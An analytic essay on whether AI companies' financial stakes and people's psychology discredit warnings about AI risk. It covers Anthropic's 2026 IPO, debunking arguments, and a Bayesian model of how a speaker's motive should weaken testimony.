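Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are behind much of the online campaign that portrays AI warnings as a "psyop", a psychological operation to manipulate the public. He concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Wilcox looks at funding on the other side, pointing out that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, helps to fund the Tarbell Center for AI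 Journalism, which has placed fellows at newspapers including the Guardian. Both men may be right about the funding, but it isn't evidence about how AI will behave.

The financial interest in reassurance is simpler than the interest in warning. Companies usually want people to think their products are safe, whereas a company that calls its own product dangerous may attract investors, regulators, or both. Anyone who discounts the warnings of AI companies should therefore discount the reassurances of chip sellers at least as much. But many people who doubt the danger don't sell chips. Huang's finances are no reason to discount the opinion of Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who told journalists that they were treating people in the industry as experts while ignoring critical voices.

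### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changed

For most of 2026, critics talked about money that AI companies hoped to raise. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) noted in June that within two weeks both companies had published warnings, released their most powerful models and filed confidentially to go public.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Reuters, as quoted in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), reported that the company had raised more than any previous stock-market debut on record. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and private sales to companies including Nvidia and Google raised another $26 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at about $97. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the seven founders sold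 more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. A Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) put their combined stakes at nearly $150 billion.

The founders also kept control. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains that they hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders, who are therefore freer than most executives to say things that shareholders dislike. But their wealth still depends on the share price, and they can't sell most of their remaining shares for up to a year.

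The founders clearly have an enormous financial interest, but it is unclear whether warnings raise or lower the share price. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reports that some investors were nervous about a crackdown on AI by the next Congress, and warnings make a crackdown more likely. But Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range after months of warnings, so the warnings can't have frightened investors very much. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. A slowdown might hurt the company by reducing the revenue it needs to meet those commitments, or it might spare it from having to make even larger ones.

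Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. Because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, companies have a reason to list every risk they can think of. Anthropic might well have included this warning even if its leaders thought the risk was small, so the threat of lawsuits doesn't necessarily make it more credible than a speech.

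The warnings continued after Anthropic had sold its shares, although they should have become less useful by then if their only purpose was to sell those shares. *We Did Warn You* (2026), a satirical piece by The Random Archivist, records that on 30 November Dario Amodei published his second essay on slowing down, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. This is only weak evidence against the theory that the warnings were advertising, because Anthropic's founders still have shares to sell and OpenAI may go public in 2027.

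### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the critics in "AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot" (October 2026). He thinks the stories about advertising, distraction and regulatory capture are all "clearly false", and gives three reasons.

His first reason is that experts with no ties to big AI companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers, who he says are mostly academics, and points to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and several people who left AI companies and then campaigned against the danger. He concludes that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have left or were never there.

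If that is true, it seriously weakens the theory that companies invented the danger, because the companies' profits can't explain why people who don't share in them are afraid. But a list of well-known names doesn't establish it, since someone could also list unworried academics. Unaffiliated people can also have an interest. The Contrarian notes that research groups influenced by Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideas, including his own institute, have received many millions of dollars from Silicon Valley, and a group that warns about AI can probably raise more money when people are frightened.

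Alexander's argument also implies, though he doesn't say so, that if independent experts are as worried as company heads, a listener can ignore the company heads and still have most of the same testimony. The listener would lose whatever company heads know from unreleased systems, which is the part of their testimony that outsiders are least able to check.

His second reason is that the leaders said the same things before they had AI companies. Amodei debated the risk at length in writing with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told a podcast that he hoped AI developers would cooperate instead of racing. He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman, OpenAI's president,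 kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any AI business. In February 2015, ten months before starting OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

The AI researcher David Krueger made the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said the theory that warnings are a publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because the concerns are decades old. He acknowledged that company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

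Alexander is right that Amodei didn't invent his belief in order to sell shares, because he expressed it in 2013 and a share sale in 2026 can't have caused it. But a belief held for thirteen years could still be wrong. Nobody in 2013 had seen anything like today's systems, so evidence from them can't have caused his original belief either. His current warnings are informative only to the extent that they would have been milder if those systems had turned out to be safer.

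Altman's early statement helps Alexander less than Amodei's does. Altman wanted regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". If he already planned to start a company and counted it among the good guys, he stood to gain from that policy.

Alexander himself observes that the warnings have recently become much more dire, and the early record can't explain that change either. It might be due to events such as the attack on Hugging Face in July, or to both companies preparing to sell shares. These things happened in the same months, so the dates alone don't favour either explanation. People with nothing to sell also became louder at that time, which helps Alexander's case. Robert O'Callahan, for instance, resigned from a Google team that was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

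Alexander's third reason is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". Swoboda and colleagues offer some support for this, since they think companies would be taking a risk by using future dangers as a distraction, because worried politicians and voters would probably demand more regulation now. Zvi points out that AI companies discourage their own employees from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure, which would be strange if such talk were good marketing.

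These are reasons to doubt that anyone planned the warnings as a trick, although companies do sometimes adopt bad plans. A company that wanted to control its message might also silence its employees while its chief executive gave speeches. And not all employees have been silent. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

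But a critic can argue for believing interested speakers less without alleging a plot. An executive can believe everything he says about danger and still choose to say it when it most helps his company. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many of these views about safety are "very genuinely held" but still sees a conflict of interest. Alexander's essay is a good response to people who call the warnings a hoax, but it doesn't address von Thun's concern about conflicts of interest among sincere speakers.

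### People who gave up money to speak

Some people who warn about AI have acted against their financial interests. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander says refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too, but doesn't give a figure. Coxon seems to have kept at least some of his shares, since Zvi reports he has pledged to donate them.

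Self-interest is a poor explanation for a warning that costs the speaker money, so Kokotajlo and Coxon are more likely to be sincere than someone whose warning cost nothing. Their sincerity doesn't show that they are right, since people have given up far more than money for false beliefs. How much more likely they are to be sincere depends partly on what else they gained. Kokotajlo now leads an advocacy organisation, and Coxon became famous within days. Wilcox finds it suspicious that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon the day after he resigned. This is hardly evidence either way, because both a man who wanted attention and a man who thought everyone was in danger would accept that kind of help.

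The resignations also may not be separate pieces of evidence. Kokotajlo says he advised Coxon before Coxon quit, so the two may have relied on some of the same arguments. And employees who leave an AI company feeling calm about the future have little reason to announce it, so the public hears mostly from the worried ones.

Employees who stay are harder to interpret than those who quit. The Zeteo article accuses Hubinger of "capitalist nihilism" for continuing to build something that he thinks might kill everyone. Alexander argues that worried employees need not quit, because if the race continues without them, it is better to have people who care about alignment inside the companies. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build such a thing needs "a damn good reason" not to stop. Alexander and Zvi agree that AI is very dangerous but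 disagree about whether resigning helps, so an employee's decision to stay is only weak evidence that he or she doesn't believe in the danger.

### The danger and the plan

Kokotajlo can fear catastrophe and still think the companies' talk weakens the will to prevent it, because a company's interest affects the claim "AI is dangerous" differently from the claim "our plan for oversight is the right one."

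AI companies have financial reasons both to say that AI is dangerous and to deny it, and many people outside the companies think it is dangerous. A company's interest is much clearer when it recommends a particular plan for oversight, because it gains from rules it can follow cheaply, especially if its rivals can't. People outside the companies who think AI is dangerous often reject such plans.

Amodei's September essay asked AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to their models and to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) calls these remedies "relatively toothless" and sees no real sign that Anthropic is slowing down. Stosz, who is less dismissive, says many evaluators want more access, but that it isn't clear what the companies mean by it, or whether evaluators could investigate thoroughly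 and stay independent.

In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Zvi, in *AI #191*, describes it as similar to the FRONTIER Act, an existing proposal, but weaker. According to a hostile account in Zeteo, regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. An Anthropic spokesperson called the bill's contents "sensible policies".

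A weak bill fits the simpler theory that Anthropic wants rules it can easily comply with, but not the theory that it wants rules so strict that only giant companies can afford them. A frightened person might also propose a weak bill if he thought nothing stronger could pass. Listeners who can't judge the bill for themselves have good reason to give more weight to experts who won't have to obey it.

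The companies' position on foreign competitors calls for similar care. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and many of the best are Chinese. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that they are only about four months behind the leading closed American models, and reports that OpenAI now supports efforts in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic has lobbied for such limits for years. Von Thun says of the American companies, "They don't have huge moats", so they would benefit from anything that held these competitors back. One safety argument for restricting open-weight models is that nobody can recall one after releasing it, and this argument is equally good whether or not the person making it sells a closed model.

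People who offer reassurance also make two claims, that the danger is small and that governments don't need to act. Sacks could be right about extinction and still be wrong about regulation. The two writers in Breakthrough Journal doubt that AI will act on motives of its own and are sceptical of estimates of doom, but they think governments need to deal with the damage that criminals and hostile states could do with AI.

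## The view that psychology explains beliefs about AI better than evidence does

Most people who fear AI, and most who feel calm about it, have nothing to sell. Some critics think something other than evidence produced these people's beliefs too, and they infer this from the content of the belief or the kind of person who holds it.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave an example of this view in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (December 2017). Elon Musk had described an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang pointed out that every technology start-up also wants to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors. He considered the theory that Google and Facebook were spreading fear to distract people from their own conduct, but rejected it because Mark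 Zuckerberg, who would have had good reason to join in, was complacent about AI. Chiang thought the fears were "probably genuine" but reflected "the inability of technologists to conceive of moderation as a virtue" rather than a real threat. In his view, billionaires imagined a machine that would stop at nothing because they had behaved that way themselves.

### How a debunking argument works

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives its general form:

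- Causal premise: a certain process explains why the person holds the belief.
- Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth, so it could easily have produced the belief even if the belief were false.
- Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

Chiang's essay describes what psychologists call projection, in which people attribute their own traits to something else. If tycoons would have imagined a ruthless machine no matter what real machines turn out to be like, then their imagining one is not evidence about AI.

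The conclusion is "unjustified" rather than "false" because a bad process can produce a true belief. Suppose a man thinks a mushroom is poisonous because he dislikes its colour. He would dislike the colour just as much if the mushroom were harmless, so his belief is unjustified. But the mushroom may still be poisonous, so it would be reckless to eat it just because his belief is unjustified.

The likelihood ratio shows how far a successful debunking can go. Suppose that people who follow the evidence would be alarmed 90% of the time if AI is dangerous and 10% of the time if it isn't. Some other people would be alarmed either way, because of their temperament or history. A listener who starts at 20% meets one alarmed person and can't tell which kind of person it is:

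| Share of people who would be alarmed either way | Likelihood ratio of one person's alarm | The listener moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 69% |
| One in ten | 4.8 | 54% |
| Half | 1.7 | 30% |
| All | 1 | 20% |

A critic doesn't have to attribute everyone's alarm to psychology to weaken it as evidence. If even one person in ten is alarmed for psychological reasons, the ratio falls by nearly half. But however many such people there are, the listener's estimate can't fall below 20%, because the ratio never falls below 1.

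The epistemic premise is usually harder to support than the causal one. People back away from cliff edges out of a fear they never reasoned their way into, and that fear is quite a good guide to where the danger is. A critic who shows that a belief about AI came from an emotion therefore also has to show that the emotion is a poor guide to AI.

Roger White (2010), in *You Just Believe That Because…*, doubts that learning the cause of a belief undermines it much by itself. He discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Cohen noticed that people who had studied at Oxford, as he had, tended to accept it, while people who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. This seems alarming because the choice of university has nothing to do with whether the distinction is sound. White's answer, roughly, is that Cohen should be troubled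 because capable people heard the arguments and disagreed with him, which would be just as troubling if they had all gone to the same university.

Katia Vavova (*Irrelevant Influences*, 2018) argues that irrelevant influences on a belief are only sometimes evidence of error. She thinks people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief itself, to think they are mistaken. Being unable to prove one's own reliability isn't such a reason. Nobody can prove that from scratch, so a rule requiring such proof would force everyone to give up nearly everything they believe.

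Her principle rules out the common argument that AI is safe, so people who fear it must be wrong, and trauma or greed must be the cause. An independent reason would be something like a record of false alarms, raised by the same people or prompted by the same emotion, about questions whose answers are now known.

### Fear of AI as a picture of something else

Chiang's evidence for projection is mainly that the feared machine resembles the companies whose leaders fear it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied the following month in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), which showed how easily anyone can find such resemblances. By the same reasoning, Einstein would have imagined stars that suck in everything around them because he was a superstar who helped physics departments take resources from the humanities. Watson and Crick would have imagined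 a molecule made of two intertwined strands because they worked closely as a pair. But black holes and DNA are real, and if a critic can find a resemblance as easily for real things as for imaginary ones, finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Alexander says he is very reluctant to diagnose projection in patients he doesn't know well. He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing the children.

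He also disputes Chiang's account of the fear's origin. He says the theory came from Nick Bostrom, a professor at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. He adds that Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. If he is right, the tycoons' habits can't explain where the idea came from, though they might still explain why the tycoons found it so convincing.

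Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang's real subject was capitalism. One of them summarised Chiang as arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous, which doesn't imply that AI is safe. This is a fair description of most of the essay. But Chiang does deny that the threat is real, and some of his reasons have nothing to do with anyone's psychology, so a reader can assess them without knowing anything about billionaires. He says that people have defined superintelligence so vaguely that they could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, and that the methods behind a Go-playing program were no use for physical tasks like scrambling eggs. The remark about Go is nine years old and has little bearing on current systems, but the one about vagueness still deserves an answer.

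The economist Robin Hanson instead points to "othering", the habit of banding together against a group by calling it dangerously different. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he observes that frightened people have often done this. Most people now say they disapprove of othering humans, or even animals, but Hanson thinks othering AIs is becoming respectable. He regards future AIs as humanity's descendants, so he sees the fear of them as hostility towards heirs who won't resemble us. *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quotes Hanson's claim that the best single explanation of why opinions differ is that "some of us 'other' the AIs more".

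If Hanson is right about that, his factor explains why people disagree, but not who is correct. Wariness of strangers would also explain why people disagree about whether to open the door at midnight to a man who says he has come to read the gas meter, and the wary ones would have the better judgement. Carlsmith agrees that worrying about AI involves worrying about an uncontrolled "other", but he asks whether that is always the bad kind of othering. Othering is a prejudice only if the grounds for fear are poor, so Hanson has to show that they are poor before he can dismiss the fears as prejudice.

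### Valentine's trauma explanation

Michael Smith, who writes as Valentine, has been part of the community of people who worry about AI. In 2012 he co-founded CFAR, an organisation that taught reasoning skills and split off from Yudkowsky's institute. According to his LessWrong profile, he had by then been trying to save the world for about a decade. He left CFAR in 2018, and says he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

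In about June 2025 he posted *Consider chilling out in 2028* on LessWrong, a forum where many people expect AI to cause a catastrophe. The post suggests that some very intelligent people on the forum suffered a trauma before they could speak. His example is an infant whose mother wouldn't hold it. The infant doesn't yet have the concept of a mother, or even of objects that continue to exist, so it can't remember the pain as an event. Instead, the pain affects how the whole world seems to it.

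The infant wants someone to hold it, and can ask only by crying. Valentine suggests that the adult cries by describing the world as horrifying. When many such people meet, they confirm one another's horror, which feels a little like being heard. But nobody gets comfort, so they describe the horror more loudly. The alarm would then keep growing even if the danger didn't. A friend of his compared this to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever.

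Valentine says there is a real concern about AI, with some sound logic behind it, and he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He isn't sure that anything like his story is happening on LessWrong. In the comments he guesses that the danger is "exaggerated but not fabricated". He worries that a distressed person may use a real problem to voice their distress, and choose words for their effect instead of their accuracy. His claim is more careful than Chiang's but harder to check, because he has to show how much of the alarm is excessive.

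His best evidence for the epistemic premise is a list of failed prophecies that he heard from his parents. People warned that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation before the 21st century. They feared the year 2000, and then the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. This is the kind of independent reason that Vavova asks for, since anyone can see that these disasters didn't happen. But the list counts against all predictions of catastrophe, including those by people with happy childhoods, so it doesn't support the trauma explanation in particular. The sample is also biased, because no one would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

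A commenter offered the covid pandemic as a smaller disaster that supports the other side. When it began, people told him to stop worrying because earlier panics had come to nothing, and he was right to ignore them. A fair record of past alarms would have to include those that proved justified.

### The objections, and the search for a test

One commenter found the trauma explanation "too much like Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's term for explaining why an opponent is wrong before showing that he is. Valentine replied that he wanted to agree on signs that would distinguish the two possibilities and check them later, without declaring anyone wrong in advance. That is a reasonable defence, because Lewis's Bulver never considers that his opponent might be right. Still, Valentine spends much more of the post explaining the exaggeration than showing that there is any.

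Another commenter asked how an argument that has led people outside LessWrong to the same conclusion could become wrong because people on LessWrong also accept it. A third said that the danger of building a superintelligence without reliable ways to control it doesn't depend on whether Hinton, Bengio and others "were held as a baby". That commenter also found it implausible that trauma would distort so many accomplished researchers' judgement about AI risk but not about questions where people can check the answers.

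The causal premise has a serious problem, because infant trauma in one online community can't explain why many AI researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues took the risk of extinction seriously. It might explain a little of their worry indirectly, if they got their ideas from people in that community.

When someone asked Valentine whether he would offer the same explanation for forecasters with no connection to LessWrong, he said he thought so, but he was less attached to trauma than to the idea that frightening predictions spread because they are frightening. This second hypothesis is better because it doesn't require knowing anything about people's infancy, and the discussion under *Consider chilling out in 2028* contains some evidence for it. Valentine had thought that nearly everyone was worried about human-level AI arriving within a few years. A commenter told him that most people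 he knew with fairly short forecasts considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. "I honestly didn't know that", Valentine replied. He had known the community since 2011, but he had heard the alarming forecasts and missed the milder ones. This selection distorts what listeners hear even if every forecaster is level-headed, and listeners can correct for it by looking up the full range of forecasts.

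Other commenters proposed their own psychological explanations. Believing that the world will end may give people an excuse for not paying bills or washing dishes. They may also want the company that a shared fear provides, or enjoy belonging to an enlightened few. These explanations all seem about as plausible as infant trauma, which is a reason not to put much trust in any of them merely because it fits.

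The trauma explanation is also compatible with nearly any denial. One commenter reported feeling calm most of the time, and Valentine answered that the explanation might not apply to him but could still apply to a majority. Another said he was more traumatised than most people there but expected AI to take much longer. Valentine counted this as slight evidence against his view, but noted that most kinds of trauma don't make people fear AI, just as most don't make them alcoholics. Both answers are sensible, but if no individual can be a counterexample, only a comparison of groups could refute the theory. Valentine admitted in the post that people without the problem might find it hard to prove they didn't have it, and said they could reasonably ignore his idea as a "hard-to-falsify distraction".

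In one exchange, Valentine described two worlds, one heading for an AI disaster and another in which terrified people only experience it that way. He said that even a compelling argument for doom couldn't show which world was real, because terrified people would find such arguments compelling anyway. A commenter replied that people may be terrified whether AI is dangerous or safe, so discovering their terror doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. Valentine agreed that this was true from the outside, but said the terror could bias people's analysis, and they might have to deal with it before they could see clearly.

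If the distortion were that severe, it would be a problem for Valentine too, because people who can't assess any argument about AI also can't assess whether their fear of it is exaggerated. A reader who isn't terrified doesn't need to wait for the people who are, and can look for mistakes in their arguments.

Valentine mainly answered his critics by saying that he wanted a test that could prove him wrong. He had proposed January 2028 as a date to reconsider, but when commenters told him how many forecasts ran well past it, he accepted that this was messier than he had hoped. The commenters suggested two tests that could start sooner.

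One idea was to measure how people feel, using a standard mood questionnaire or the variability of their heart rate. Researchers could see whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of the danger, and whether those who take up something like exercise or meditation both feel better and become less convinced. Valentine liked the idea. If relief from distress regularly lowered people's estimates of the danger, without any new information about AI, that would be good evidence that distress had been raising them. It wouldn't show which estimates were accurate, though, because calm people might be underestimating the danger.

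The other suggestion was to look at what people choose to work on. Its author thinks predicting when powerful AI will arrive is more exciting than useful, and that the reverse is true of studying the inner workings of AI models. A community that spends too much time on dates may be following its emotions, but there are also more ordinary reasons to discuss dates, such as that anyone can have an opinion about them. The author's impression was that most people in AI safety fit Valentine's description and a sizeable group doesn't. Nobody in the discussion reported having run either test.

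### Praise, consistency and Andrew Ng's reservations

*The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, lists the familiar commercial incentives for warning about AI and some more personal ones. Ng published it on 30 October 2024 in the Halloween issue of The Batch, the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, the education company he founded. According to Ng, warnings attract attention with little effort and let people present themselves as saviours. He adds that someone who persuades lawmakers to regulate AI may also be able to start a business that helps companies comply.

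Ng then describes how sincere people might become more extreme. They begin with a mild statement about the dangers of AI and receive attention or praise, so they make a stronger one. After a few steps they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said, and some go on to make still stronger statements. He says he has seen people begin this process, but he doesn't name them or say how many.

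But evidence can produce the same drift. Someone who became more alarmed after the attack on Hugging Face may have gained followers and learned something about AI in the same week. People who call the danger science fiction can also win praise, from developers who don't want new rules. Ng had already told readers of The Batch (2023) that sensationalist claims about extinction would cause serious harm, so he would have had to contradict himself to take the danger more seriously a year later. He also says he strongly favours open source, which he thinks some safety rules threaten. By his own account, then, the pressure to be consistent applies to him too, but that is no reason to think he is wrong.

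Ng seems aware of the problem. After listing these motives, he writes that any specific person's motives are "hard to guess", and that arguments about the substance should carry the most weight. He still thinks motives are worth understanding, because this helps him to empathise with people and predict what they will do. The distinction is sensible, since knowing that a politician wants to look like a saviour may help to predict how he will vote on a safety bill, but not what an AI system will do.

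His reservation weakens the causal premise for individuals, but the premise could still hold on average. If praise tends to raise people's estimates, a listener could lower the average estimate slightly without knowing whose was inflated. The listener would need measurements to decide how much to lower it, and Ng has none.

He had taken a more useful approach the year before, when he sought out people who feared extinction and asked them how it could happen. They mentioned a malicious person using AI to create a biological weapon, and an AI system driving humans to extinction by accident. Other people can check those scenarios for flaws. In the 2024 letter, he starts by calling the dangers unrealistic and then asks why well-informed people believe in them anyway, so his explanation is useful only if the dangers really are unrealistic.

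### The charge that optimists are in denial

People who expect AI to go well are diagnosed in the same way. One of Valentine's commenters told him that his reasoning was plainly normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that life will continue much as before. This debunking argument has the same form as the others: the wish for a normal life would have made people calm whether or not AI was dangerous, so their calm is unjustified. It also has the same gap, because expecting tomorrow to resemble today is usually a very reliable habit. The critic needs a reason based on facts about AI to think that the habit fails in this case.

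Some explanations of alarm explain calm equally well. Valentine's father believed that people can't face their own deaths, so they suppress the fear and then see catastrophe everywhere. But someone who can't bear to think about death might instead refuse to believe in a catastrophe that is really coming. Chiang's method is just as easy to reverse. One could argue that executives imagine an obedient machine because they are used to obedient employees.

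Explaining one side's beliefs by psychology does not show that the other side is right, though debunkers on both sides often assume it does. Some conclude that AI is safe because fear explains the warnings, and others that it is deadly because denial explains the reassurance. But the claim that AI is safe also depends on hidden technical facts, such as how hard alignment is, so it needs reasons as much as the warning does. A listener who dismisses both groups is left with whatever he or she believed before hearing from them.

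One commenter noted that many people put the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 5–20%, and argued that discarding the suspect arguments wouldn't change this enough to affect what is worth working on. He may be right about what is worth working on, but the range can't serve as a neutral starting point, because some of the people behind it are people whose judgement Valentine questions.

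## What a motive can reveal about a hidden technical fact

Philosophers and psychologists have a model of how much a speaker's motive should weaken their testimony. It assumes the listener is unsure both whether a claim is true and whether the speaker is reliable.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, designed the model for scientific instruments that might be faulty and extended it to witnesses in a book the following year. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, applied it to everyday arguments.

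### A speaker who may be unreliable

Let H be a hidden technical fact, for example that today's methods of alignment will fail on much more capable systems. Let T be a speaker's statement that H is true. The listener needs four numbers:

- r is the speaker's reliability, the probability that what the speaker says depends on the facts.
- p is the probability that a reliable speaker says T if H is true.
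- q is the probability that a reliable speaker says T if H is false.
- a is the probability that an unreliable speaker says T, which is the same whether H is true or false.

A reliable speaker can still be wrong, because good evidence sometimes misleads, so p is less than 1 and q is more than 0. Bovens and Hartmann treat an unreliable instrument as a randomiser, with a as the "randomization parameter". An unreliable speaker in this sense doesn't always say the opposite of the truth, just as a thermometer stuck at 30 degrees is right whenever the temperature is 30 degrees.

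A motive can lower r, because it gives the speaker a reason to say T regardless of the facts. It also helps determine a. Among speakers who ignore the facts, those who profit from fear will nearly always say that AI is dangerous, and those who profit from calm will hardly ever say so.

Reliability also depends on knowledge. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, give the example of a carpenter who is an expert on wood but may recommend the wrong kind if she has a surplus to sell. Her motive matters because people would otherwise rely on her knowledge. If a speaker never knew much about alignment, r was already low, and discovering a motive changes little.

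To get the likelihood ratio, consider how T could come about if H is true. With probability r the speaker is reliable and says T with probability p. With probability 1 − r the speaker is unreliable and says T with probability a. Adding these together, and doing the same for the case where H is false, gives:

P(T given H) = rp + (1 − r)a

P(T given not-H) = rq + (1 − r)a

likelihood ratio = [rp + (1 − r)a] / [rq + (1 − r)a]

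The top line exceeds the bottom line by r(p − q). Reliable speakers are more likely to say T when it is true, so p is larger than q and the difference can't be negative. So in this model the ratio never falls below 1, however unreliable the speaker is.

### What happens when a listener discovers a motive

All numbers from here on are invented, except those from a named experiment. Suppose a listener thinks H is 20% likely, and that p is 0.8, q is 0.2 and a is 0.9. A woman who seems to have nothing at stake says that H is true, and the listener puts her reliability at 0.9. The ratio is 0.81 / 0.27, or 3. This raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, so the listener now thinks H is 43% likely.

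The listener then learns that she owns part of a company that sells protection against rogue AI, and lowers r to 0.3. The ratio becomes 0.87 / 0.69, or 1.26, and belief in H should be 24%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 situations like this one, H is true in 200, and she says T in 174 of them. H is false in the other 800, and she says T in 552. She is therefore right in 174 of the 726 cases where she says T, which is 24%.

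If the listener decides that she would have spoken regardless of the facts, r is 0. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.9, and belief returns to 20%. Her business interest can cancel the effect of her statement, but it can't lower belief below 20%.

The same is true of people who offer reassurance. Suppose a man says that H is false. An unreliable speaker would say this 90% of the time whether or not H is true, while a reliable one would say it 80% of the time when H is false and 20% of the time when H is true. If r, the probability that he is reliable, is 0.9, his reassurance lowers the listener's belief in H from 20% to 8%. If the listener then learns that he sells AI chips and r drops to 0.3, that belief should rise to 17%. Learning his motive should undo most of the reassurance, but it should not leave the listener more worried than before he spoke.

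Hahn and colleagues point out that a partly reliable source can change beliefs only by a limited amount, however strong its evidence. Even if a reliable speaker would never be wrong about H, so that p is 1 and q is 0, the woman's statement would raise belief only to 27% at a reliability of 0.3, because the listener mainly doubts whether she is reporting evidence at all. If she has proof, she can get past this limit by publishing it, since a listener who can check the proof no longer needs to trust her.

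### Whether people reason this way

Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people combine the source and the content of an argument roughly as the model requires. In the first, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues on four subjects, such as the safety of a new drug. In different versions, one speaker said the drug was safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. He had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the other speaker should be. They gave higher ratings when the source was better and when there were more experiments, and the two together raised the ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects.

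In the second study, 120 undergraduates at Cardiff University rated their belief that an energy drink called Fizz would give them energy, before and after reading a message about it. The message came from a consumer watchdog or a circular email, and its evidence was strong, weak or very weak. The source made a significant difference only to the weak message, which changed people's minds more when it came from the watchdog. Participants who read strong evidence from the watchdog still rated their belief at only 7.6 out of 10 on average. This might reflect the limit on partly reliable sources, but Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that it might also reflect people's reluctance to use the ends of a scale.

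These results fit the model, but so would many others, because the model allows the source to matter either more or less as the evidence gets stronger. The experiments also didn't isolate motives. A circular email may be unreliable because the sender is selling something or because the sender knows nothing. Research cited in *Under the Influence* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It found that people consider a scientific study less credible when they learn that it had private funding.

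People may also react more strongly to unreliable speakers than Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 91 people online to rate how convincing they found various claims, on a scale from 0 to 10, and then asked again after naming a speaker. Ratings rose by 1.9 on average when the speaker was reliable, such as a nurse recommending a cough remedy, and fell by 0.72 when the speaker was unreliable, such as a drug addict recommending the same remedy or a used-car salesman praising a car. According to the model, an unreliable speaker should have left the ratings unchanged.

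In a rival model by Olsson and Angere, speakers can be "anti-reliable", meaning that they are more likely to say something if it is false. A listener should then find a claim less likely after hearing them make it. For the addict's advice to be evidence against valium as a cough remedy, he would have to recommend it more often if it didn't work, and there is no obvious reason why he would. Some participants may have been rating how persuasive the speaker sounded instead of how likely the claim was. If they did believe the claims less, they mistook a reason to discount the speaker's word for a reason to think the claims false.

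### Statements against interest

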